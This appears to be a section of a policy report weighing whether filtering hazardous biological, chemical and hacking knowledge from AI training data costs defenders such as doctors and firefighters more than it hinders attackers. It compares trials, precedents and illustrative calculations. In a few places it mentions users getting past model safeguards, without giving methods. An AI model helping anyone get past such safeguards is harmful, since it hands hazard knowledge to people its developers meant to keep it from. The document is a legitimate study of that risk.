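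Early enrolment is still clearly worth the trouble for a security team with stable staff. It is much less realistic for someone who doesn't expect to need the restricted source. A toxicologist would register for a poisons model, but a family doctor who may see one nerve agent casualty in a lifetime has no reason to.

### Older need-to-know rules

Governments had to decide whom to trust with hazards long before AI developers did. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it keeps anthrax bacteria or any of several dozen other pathogens and toxins. Everyone with access needs clearance based on an FBI background check. The law bars some people altogether, including those with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. These rules are based on legislation from 2001 and 2002 that has no expiry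 date.

These rules restrict the material much more than the knowledge, so a doctor needs no clearance to read about anthrax. They also make an exception for people who come across the hazard by accident. If a rural hospital's laboratory grows anthrax from a patient's blood, it doesn't need to have registered beforehand, but it must report the finding, secure the sample, and transfer or destroy it within seven days of identifying it. OpenAI's published conditions for Daybreak have no such exception for a defender who discovers an attack before applying. The company has made exceptions, but a small team can't count on getting one.

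The United States also restricted access to information about chemical plants. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, people needed training and a reason for access before they could read a plant's security plan or similar documents. Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, so the government could no longer enforce its security requirements. Two years later, Congress hadn't restored that authority.

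A 1986 US law takes almost the opposite approach, giving local firefighters hazard information without requiring background checks. Many plants must report their hazardous chemicals to the state, a local planning committee and the local fire department. A volunteer company gets the list because it would be first at the fire. This is a good model for frontline responders, but they also need training to act on the information. In 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. State and local officials had received reports of the ammonium nitrate stored there, but the local volunteer firefighters had not trained for a fire that could make it explode.

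### Two versions from one filtered model

Much like Rathi and Radford, O'Brien has proposed combining filtering with registration. A developer would train one filtered base model and split it into two versions before the final stage, which teaches a model to follow instructions. More than 99% of users would get the general version, which O'Brien thinks might know enough for someone up to the first year of a doctorate. The second version would learn from the removed text and other sensitive material before its final stage, and only people who had registered in advance, such as biologists, could use it.

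The extra training needn't be expensive. When the *Deep Ignorance* team trained its finished models on the flagged papers, it used 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

Those models didn't match the unfiltered one, so a developer would probably need to train on more text or repeat the text more times. The developer would also have to finish, test and host two models at every release. Anthropic avoids most of this by putting one model behind two sets of safeguards, which it can adjust without retraining.

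OpenAI already does something partly similar with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it made by training GPT-5.6 Sol further on security tasks. There is no sign, though, that it had filtered hacking text out of Sol's data. GPT-5.6-Cyber is better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but it did worse in a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. Registered users of O'Brien's second version might similarly get a model that knows more about poisons but is worse at some ordinary part of the work.

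The strongest argument for two versions is that they reduce the risk of leaks. If one model serves everyone, every copy contains the hazard knowledge, and a member of the public who gets past the safeguards can reach it. With O'Brien's split, the public version has little to extract, and the developer could even release it for download. The knowledge would be in fewer places and available to fewer accounts, but it would be more concentrated there, so a stolen login or a dishonest member could do more harm. Vetting reduces that risk, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

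Some defenders would want to run the registered version on their own machines, as Hugging Face did to keep stolen credentials out of other companies' hands. A developer could hardly agree to that, because if one customer leaked the parameters, anyone could download the knowledge that the filter was supposed to keep from the public, and the developer couldn't recall it. Defenders would have to use the developer's servers and accept that the developer would monitor their use and could cut off their access.

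Adjustable safeguards also let a provider open a single subject to a single user, whereas O'Brien's second version gives every registered user everything the developer put back. A developer could train several specialised versions, but that would multiply the costs. Anthropic designed GRAM to avoid that expense, but hasn't shown that the method works on models as large as the ones it sells.

O'Brien's proposal makes most sense if, as he suggests, dangerous knowledge benefits a fairly small group of scientists while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. That may be roughly right for work on dangerous viruses. But the proposal doesn't suit the emergency doctors and firefighters who need to recognise the effects of a poison, because there are far too many of them and few know in advance that they will need this knowledge. A developer could keep guidance on recognition and treatment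 in the general version and require registration only for specialist research. This would require a filter that reliably distinguishes hospital protocols from weapons documents.

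## What experts and frontline responders each lose

O'Brien's scheme would give the hazard knowledge to registered specialists, who may need it least. If so, experts lose little from filtering, and frontline responders, who know less and have less time, lose more. We can roughly check this claim against the cases and several trials of AI assistance, although none of the trials compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one.

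### The cases side by side

The table shows which of the four tests (existence, time, application and permission) each substitute fails. The deadlines are approximate. "Measured" means someone compared results with and without the filtered text, and "inferred" means the estimate is drawn from the events or from tests of other models.

| Defender and problem | Deadline | Best substitute | Test it fails | Likely loss | Basis |
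|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire crew, readable number on the tank car | Minutes | Printed guidebook | None | Close to zero | Inferred |
| Fire crew, number hidden | Minutes | General guide, emergency centre | Time | Could be large | Unknown |
| Emergency doctor, unrecognised botulism | Hours | Handbook, public health line | Time, because the doctor has no name to look up | Could be large | Inferred |
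| Tokyo doctors, sarin | Minutes | Call from a doctor in Matsumoto | Time | Up to two and a half hours' delay | Inferred |
| Washington doctor, first sick postal worker | Hours | Public health advice | Existence | Close to zero | Inferred |
| County health officer, suspected anthrax | Hours | State and CDC duty lines | None, if someone answers | An hour or two of work | Inferred |
| Doctor, unsuspected radiation injury | Days | REMM, REAC/TS | Time, because nobody thinks of radiation | Could be days of delay | Unknown |
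| Rural clinic, known pesticide | Minutes | Printed local protocol | None | Close to zero | Inferred |
| Rural clinic, unlabelled poison | Minutes | Colleagues, a poison centre abroad | Time | Could be large | Unknown |
| Four-person security team, one script | Hours | Sandbox and decoding tools | Application, if the script is well disguised; trusted access would fail on permission | From an hour to a day | Inferred |
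| Hugging Face's responders, 17,600 actions | Hours | GLM-5.2 | None | Close to zero, but possibly days if every model were filtered | Inferred |
| Vaccine laboratory, viral proteins | Weeks | Retraining on public sequences | None | Small | Measured, for the model only |

The fire crew is on the front line in both of its rows, but its loss goes from almost nothing to possibly large when wreckage hides the number. The rural clinic's loss changes the same way when the bottle has no label. So the loss seems to depend less on the defender's rank than on whether anyone knows what the hazard is. Experts often come in after someone has begun to suspect the cause, which may make them look better protected than they are. In Litvinenko's case, the poisons unit's first tests also pointed to the wrong poison.

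### Gains by experience

The trial that comes closest to measuring how much worse doctors do without a model's help concerns rare diseases, which, like unusual poisonings, most doctors seldom see. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly assigned 84 doctors from 28 hospitals to diagnose five cases each, either with internet search alone or with search and RaDaR, an open-weight model trained on rare disease cases. Among the 76 who finished, doctors with search alone diagnosed 28.0% of cases correctly, and those who also had the model diagnosed 49.4%. Both groups took just under four minutes per case.

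The doctors would have scored 21 points lower with search instead of the model. Search still helped, since doctors in the search group had scored only 11.5% unaided. The researchers found no sign that the model's benefit depended on experience, but half the doctors had four years of experience or less, and a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate difference between junior and senior doctors.

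*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises an earlier randomised trial in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. It also describes a 2026 trial in which AI help did improve diagnosis.

Several studies report the gains from AI advice separately by skill level. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 12 doctors chose treatments for 161 patients with suspected stroke, with or without advice from the model DeepSeek-R1. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing Claude Sonnet 4.5's suggestions.

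Microsoft (2024) ran separate trials of its Security Copilot assistant on novices (reported in Windows Central, *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*) and on 147 professionals (reported in Futurum Group, *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*). The research organisation RAND tested 157 people on hacking tasks, which draw on many of the skills defenders use (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

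| Study | Result | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Correct stroke treatment | 60.0% to 84.6% (junior non-specialists) | No significant gain (expert specialists) |
| *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* | Correct diagnosis | 42.2% to 68.8% (intermediate doctors) | 58.7% to 83.3% (senior doctors) |
| Microsoft | Accuracy on security tasks | 44% higher (novices) | 7% higher (professionals) |
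| Aguirre and colleagues | Completing the easiest attack | 18 points higher (novices) | 5 points higher (technical participants) |

The stroke and security results support the claim, but none is strong evidence. Yan and colleagues included only two expert specialists. Their margin of error also looks too narrow for 161 decisions, so the gains may be less certain than they appear. Most of RAND's estimates were not statistically significant, and Microsoft was testing its own product.

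The orthopaedic doctors don't fit the pattern, because the senior ones gained about as much as the others (25 points against 27). Part of both gains may come from seeing the cases a second time. The gains were probably similar because even the senior doctors had misdiagnosed four cases in ten, which left them plenty of room to improve, whereas stroke experts choosing a treatment had little. Expertise probably protects people from the effects of filtering only when they could have answered correctly without the model. A toxicologist asked about an unfamiliar infection may lose as much as a family doctor would.

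*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a larger benefit for junior doctors. Differences between four levels of doctors disappeared once they had seen a model's suggestions, but the study had seven doctors at each level and five cases, so it could have missed real differences. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) reports that novices relied on the model more than experts did, though novices' scores didn't improve significantly more.

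Giving a filtered model the right documents might close some of the gap. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval system for dermatology and tested it with five models. On questions from existing exams, it raised GPT-5's score by 0.3 percentage points and the weaker Gemma 3's by 8.6. On cases published after the models' training, the gains were 3.4 and 22.7 points. The less knowledgeable models gained the most, which is encouraging for filtered models. However, the results include only questions for which the system rated its retrieved material as sufficient, which was 45.5% of the exam questions. Doctors may get much less help with the rest.

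### An illustrative calculation

Comparing whole groups of defenders requires combining the loss per decision with the number of decisions. The numbers below are illustrative, except for two from Chanda and colleagues.

Let *s* be the chance that a doctor's first decision is correct with the best substitute, and *m* the chance that the unfiltered model is right. When the doctor is right and the model is wrong, the doctor keeps the correct decision in a share *k* of cases. When the doctor is wrong and the model is right, the doctor accepts its answer in a share *a* of cases. If their errors are unrelated, the chance of a correct decision with the model is:

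*s* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *k*] + (1 − *s*) × *m* × *a*

The 46 physicians in the dermatology study kept about 65% of their correct answers and accepted about 64% of the model's. Suppose a frontline doctor behaves like them and is right 60% of the time with the best substitute. An expert is right 90% of the time and, being better able to spot a mistake, keeps 95% of correct decisions. Let the model be right 90% of the time, roughly what the leading models scored on Meta's biology test:

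frontline doctor: 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.65) + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.64 ≈ 0.81

expert: 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95) + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.64 ≈ 0.95

Filtering then costs the frontline doctor about 21 percentage points and the expert about 5. Now suppose that 100,000 frontline doctors each need such help once in ten years, and that 500 experts each need it 20 times a year, mostly for research and planning. Each group makes 10,000 decisions a year. The table shows how many more of them would be wrong with filtering:

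| Assumption | Frontline doctors | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model right 90% of the time | 2,090 | 530 |
| Same model, but each frontline doctor needs help once in 50 years | 420 | 530 |
| Original frequency, but model right 40% of the time | −240 | −10 |

For the rarer event, experts lose more in total than frontline doctors. The two totals are equal when each frontline doctor sees about one case every 40 years. Experts lose more only because their research and planning continue when there are no patients. If their need for help fell in proportion to the number of cases, frontline doctors would still lose more.

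Nerve agent attacks are probably rarer than the crossover for most doctors, while pesticide poisoning in a farming district is far more common. Poisoning and chemical exposure together killed about 2 million people in 2019, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology*. In many places where pesticide poisoning is common, doctors have few senior colleagues available. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

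The negative numbers in the last row mean that filtering would prevent wrong decisions, mainly by frontline doctors. On these assumptions, a frontline doctor does better with the model only if it is right more than about 45% of the time. The older models in *ChEmREF* did about that well on CBRN and chemical safety questions, so filtering them might have made little difference. Reliability still varies between models. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of hospital notes on poisoned patients, ChatGPT scored below doctors on pesticide and biological toxin cases, while DeepSeek did about as well as the doctors.

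These totals treat all wrong decisions as equally harmful. A patient who doesn't get an antidote can die within an hour, whereas an expert usually has time to correct a mistake in a plan. Weighting the decisions by harm would therefore probably increase the frontline doctors' share of the loss.

### Where experts could lose more

The best evidence of a large loss to experts comes from software security. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared large US firms that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing mainly with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic excludes. The excluded firms could still use weaker models, so the study compares a frontier model with something like the best available substitute.

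The firms with access more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed relative to the excluded firms, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. These firms already employed many skilled security staff, so a better model was useful even to firms with expertise.

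However, Anthropic chose the firms, and disclosure rules differ between countries. Mosk's result also doesn't show what a filter would remove. Anthropic says the model became good at finding flaws through better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, not special training, so a model might keep much of that skill without having read about hacking.

Experts lose most when there is too much material for people to read, as with the intrusion log at Hugging Face. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft tool that sorts suspicious emails. Among 167 professional analysts, those with the tool found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. About 83% of that gain came from the tool sorting the queue and setting aside emails it classified as harmless, and 17% came from its verdicts and explanations. A handbook can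 replace some of the explanations but not the sorting.

Skilled people may also direct a model better. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a hacking contest in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Elite teams produced up to 4.1 times as much with AI, while weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. The teams presumably chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference may reflect which teams chose it. The company that ran the contest also found that the AI teams' advantage in challenges solved shrank from 3.2 times overall to 1.7 times among the top 5% of teams.

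Experts could also lose a model's help in connecting distant fields. A virologist may know one literature thoroughly and never see a useful result in another. Retrieval helps less with this, because the virologist has to know roughly what to search for. Nobody seems to have measured how often such connections help defenders.

Still, experts can often change what they work on, while an emergency doctor can't choose a different patient. Independent researchers didn't have access to Mythos Preview. After its launch, those who had worked only on the participating firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

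### Protocols and wrong answers

Frontline responders lose little when the right first step is the same for every likely hazard, such as keeping people back from a spill and calling an emergency centre. But a general protocol can be too weak for the actual hazard, as the guidebook's advice on unidentified cargo would be for a large chlorine leak. Responders also need a reason to start a protocol, which the first doctors in Goiânia didn't have.

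An unfiltered model can leave people worse off if they can't check its answers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI answers more often.

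Experience therefore helps, but not enough for experts to trust a model safely. If the expert in the illustrative calculation kept only 65% of correct decisions, as the dermatology physicians did, a model would do harm if it was right less than about 83% of the time, because experts have more correct answers to lose. Bono's professional analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the tool had labelled harmless, compared with 17% among analysts without it.

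Citations don't reliably solve the problem. Physicians in the dermatology study gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one. In the rare disease trial, doctors with the model reported high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for doctors with search alone. In a poisoning, a doctor who feels sure may not call the poison centre.

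### Which parts of the claim survive

Experts probably lose little when they look up a known hazard in their own field. They lose more when they have to search millions of lines of code or read an intrusion log, and probably also when they work outside their specialty.

Frontline responders lose the most from filtering when nobody has identified the hazard and the unfiltered model would usually have been right. They lose almost nothing once they can read a number on a tank car or a name on a bottle. A frontline doctor who wrongly concludes that a patient has food poisoning may never ask the model, in which case filtering makes no difference. Whether experts or frontline responders lose more in total is unknown, because nobody has counted how often each group would need the missing knowledge.

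## Whether the same substitutes serve attackers

Attackers can use most of the handbooks, databases and search engines that defenders use to fill a filtered model's gaps. If these substitutes fully replace the missing knowledge for defenders, it is unclear what the filter achieves.

### The argument in steps

1. A developer filters knowledge of a hazard out of a general model, and people who want that knowledge turn to the best substitute they can reach.
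2. If good substitutes are easy to reach, defenders lose little. But attackers can use them too, so the filter hardly hinders attackers.
3. If good substitutes are hard to reach, the filter hinders attackers more, but it also costs defenders more.
4. Filtering therefore has either a small benefit or a large cost.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in this form, but parts of it are familiar. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on open-source AI and bioterrorism, makes the point about attackers in step 2, arguing that a model adds no danger if people can replace it with another source with little inconvenience. It also asks for evidence that a lack of information is what stops attackers. Wei came closest to the full argument when he explained Anthropic's decision, describing narrow filters as weak and broad ones as harmful to science.

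Steps 2 and 3 assume that attackers and defenders have equal access to the same substitutes. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) examines a similar assumption about publishing AI research. It uses the term "counterfactual possession" for the extent to which each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway. If attackers and defenders differ in this, a filter could hinder one side much more than the other.

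### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual way to judge how much open models help attackers. It defines marginal risk as the risk that open-weight models add beyond what people can already do with closed models or older technology, such as web search. An analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of what open models add and asks how easily society could defend against the added risk. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties.

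Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had good tools. They made that judgement in early 2024, long before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They judged the risk considerable for fake intimate images, although people had made them with Photoshop for years. Open models let people without Photoshop skills make such images, so a model can add risk by replacing skill even when it supplies no new information.

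Biderman and Jernite, who co-wrote the paper, work for organisations that release or host open models, which may have influenced where it puts the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks. It can therefore estimate how much a filter hinders attackers but not how much defenders lose. The formula for counterfactual loss covers that loss, and it works for attackers too if "value" means progress towards an attack.

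### Time, names and the number of steps

The delay caused by filtering hurts defenders more than attackers, which counts against filtering. Someone planning an attack can spend months looking for information and would hardly notice two extra days. A fire crew beside a leaking tank car has only minutes, and a doctor with two botulism patients may lose them if a search takes two days longer.

Attackers also have the advantage of knowing which hazard they have chosen, so they can look it up by name in an index, a database or a search engine. Defenders lose most from filtering when nobody can name the poison or the disease, because these tools need a name to search for.

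Defenders can make up some of the time by searching in advance. The guidebook in the fire engine and Kapsowar's atropine protocol both came from slow work that somebody did before the emergency. Searching in advance helps only with hazards that somebody expected.

On the other hand, an attack usually takes many steps, and a failure at any of them can stop it, whereas a responder may need only one correct answer. Suppose a project has ten steps and a person with an unfiltered model has an 80% chance of completing each. If a filter lowers that to 70%, and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the project falls by about three-quarters:

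0.8¹⁰ ≈ 10.7%

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

A doctor whose chance of getting one answer right fell by the same amount would lose only 10 percentage points. The attacker's need to complete many steps is therefore a reason to favour filtering, though a weaker one if attackers can try again. With two attempts at every step, the attacker's chance of success falls from 66% to 39%, a drop of about two-fifths. Having months to work also reduces the attacker's disadvantage, because it allows more attempts.

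### Sources that help only defenders

Some substitutes are of little use to an attacker. CHEMTREC, REAC/TS and the CDC's duty officers advise people dealing with an emergency. A dishonest caller might get through, but would mostly hear how to keep people away and treat casualties. Yanagisawa's call to St. Luke's is another example, since no doctor would have phoned Aum Shinrikyo to offer help. Such sources strengthen the case for filtering because they reduce the defenders' loss while giving attackers little help.

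Trusted access should work the same way, whether the provider gives verified users a less restricted model or, as *Deep Ignorance* suggests, a separate database. But these schemes tend to reach institutions first. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to its leading models. That should help the lab's scientists, but a county health officer still has to call someone for help.

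This advantage is smallest for defenders with the fewest resources. Many rural clinics have no poison centre to call, so they depend on sources that are open to everyone. Open-weight models are also available to both sides. Anyone could have downloaded GLM-5.2, the model that helped Hugging Face's responders.

### Separating treatment from production

A developer could avoid much of the problem by removing text about making weapons and keeping text about treating their victims. Doctors can follow the CDC's advice on which drugs to give for anthrax without knowing how to prepare the spores. To the extent that a filter can separate the two kinds of text, it hinders attackers without hindering frontline responders.

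In its account of the 2025 experiment, Anthropic treats it as an open question how far harmful dual-use knowledge can be separated from harmless knowledge. Separating them is difficult partly because both can appear in the same document. A filter that works on single tokens, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, might remove only the passages about production and keep the rest of the page.

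*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies another obstacle, the difficulty of labelling so much text accurately. It favours steering hazardous knowledge into a removable part of the network, as GRAM does, because this tolerates labelling errors better. The paper cites an experiment in which the approach still worked when the labels had caught only half of the harmful examples. The model apparently also learns unlabelled text on the same subject in the removable part. This helps against attackers, but the removable part might also absorb an unlabelled treatment protocol that resembles the hazardous text. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

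Separation should work best for people who need to know only about recognition, isolation and treatment, including most frontline responders. It works badly for virologists and security analysts, whose protective work uses much of the knowledge an attacker would want. These specialists would need trusted access instead.

### Novices who need an explanation

Public information is of no use to someone who doesn't understand it. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, contrasts asking a model for a combined answer with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". An unskilled attacker has this problem, and so does a family doctor reading a toxicology paper for the first time.

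Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much a model's explanations help such people. They gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use only the internet, while others also had several leading models from 2025. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But according to a critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy was only about 5% without models and 17% with them, so even the novices with models got most answers wrong.

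Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with models averaged 28% on one set of questions about practical virology, compared with 22% for leading experts. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who used them. Novices seem to lose much of what a model offers because they ask the wrong questions or don't recognise the right answer, and a frontline responder might do the same.

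These results weaken the point in *Deep Ignorance* that an attacker could use a search tool without the model. The internet-only novices did much worse, despite having a search engine and hours to use it. The need for explanation makes a filter more useful against unskilled attackers than step 2 suggests. It also makes the filter a greater handicap for frontline responders, so attackers and defenders are alike on this point. A skilled attacker, like an expert in a familiar field, would lose less.

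### The laboratory trial of 2025

Answering questions on a computer is very different from doing laboratory work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks, which stood in for the skills needed to build a virus.

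| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core sequence, predicted by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core sequence, actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells, one of the three tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Only nine people finished the core sequence, five with the internet alone and four with AI. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

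Other results slightly favour AI. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis planned after they had seen the results. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

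The trial suggests that filtering would have hindered these novices very little. It compared people who had AI with people who had none, but someone with a filtered model would still have a capable assistant for ordinary biology. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, a routine laboratory skill that a narrow filter would probably leave in the model.

That conclusion may not hold for newer models, because the trial ended in August 2025. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often quickly give answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Participants were therefore not held back only by a lack of hands-on skill, which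 a better model might do little to fix. A more accurate model might therefore help novices more, and filtering it would then remove more of that help.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have reported results. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months and warns that nobody yet knows whether they overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory.

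### Whether a small hindrance is enough

Supporters of filtering can accept that a determined attacker will find the knowledge elsewhere. A filter only has to remove the extra help that a model would have given, and a small reduction in risk may be worthwhile if the possible harm is very large. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so at least in 2025, refusals still let through information that a filter might have kept out of the models.

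A rough calculation shows how much depends on the hazard. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a filter caused 100 additional deaths a year because doctors and responders got worse advice. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic that kills a million people by only 0.01 percentage points:

100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0001

For an attack that kills 14 people, as the one in Tokyo did by the latest count, the filter would have to prevent about seven every year:

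100 ÷ 14 ≈ 7

So step 4 doesn't follow even if attackers and defenders lose equal amounts of help, because the harm on each side can differ enormously. Filtering research on making diseases more contagious is much easier to justify than filtering toxicology, which doctors use every day to treat pesticide poisoning and overdoses.

It is harder to show that a filter achieves even the small reduction. More help in a laboratory doesn't raise the risk of an attack in proportion. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak with a future repeat of the laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. The original trial found nothing close to a fivefold effect, and a filter would remove only part of whatever help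 a model gives.

### Agents that search for themselves

The marginal benefit of filtering may also shrink as AI agents get better at research. An agent can search the web, read what it finds and combine the results, so it could recover much of what the filter removed and explain it to a novice. A developer could train the agent to refuse such work or have classifiers screen it, but if those safeguards were reliable, the developer would hardly need the filter. Wei's doubts about filtering rest partly on the prospect of such agents.

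This objection is strongest for hosted models and for documents that are easy to find. Most safeguards work only partially, so a filter could still help when a classifier misses a request. An agent built on a filtered model may also search badly, as in the botulism example. Filtering matters more for open-weight models, which have few other protections, but how much it hinders an attacker depends on whether the missing documents are online.

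Better agents would also reduce what defenders lose when models are filtered. A filtered agent that could work from "droopy eyes, slurred speech" to the public guidance on botulism would give the doctor most of what an unfiltered model offers. Agents might be able to do this before they could help an attacker, because treatment guidance is public, short and written to be followed, while an attacker would need to fit together many pieces of specialist work. But the doctor needs the answer that night, and an agent that takes an hour to find it may still be too slow.
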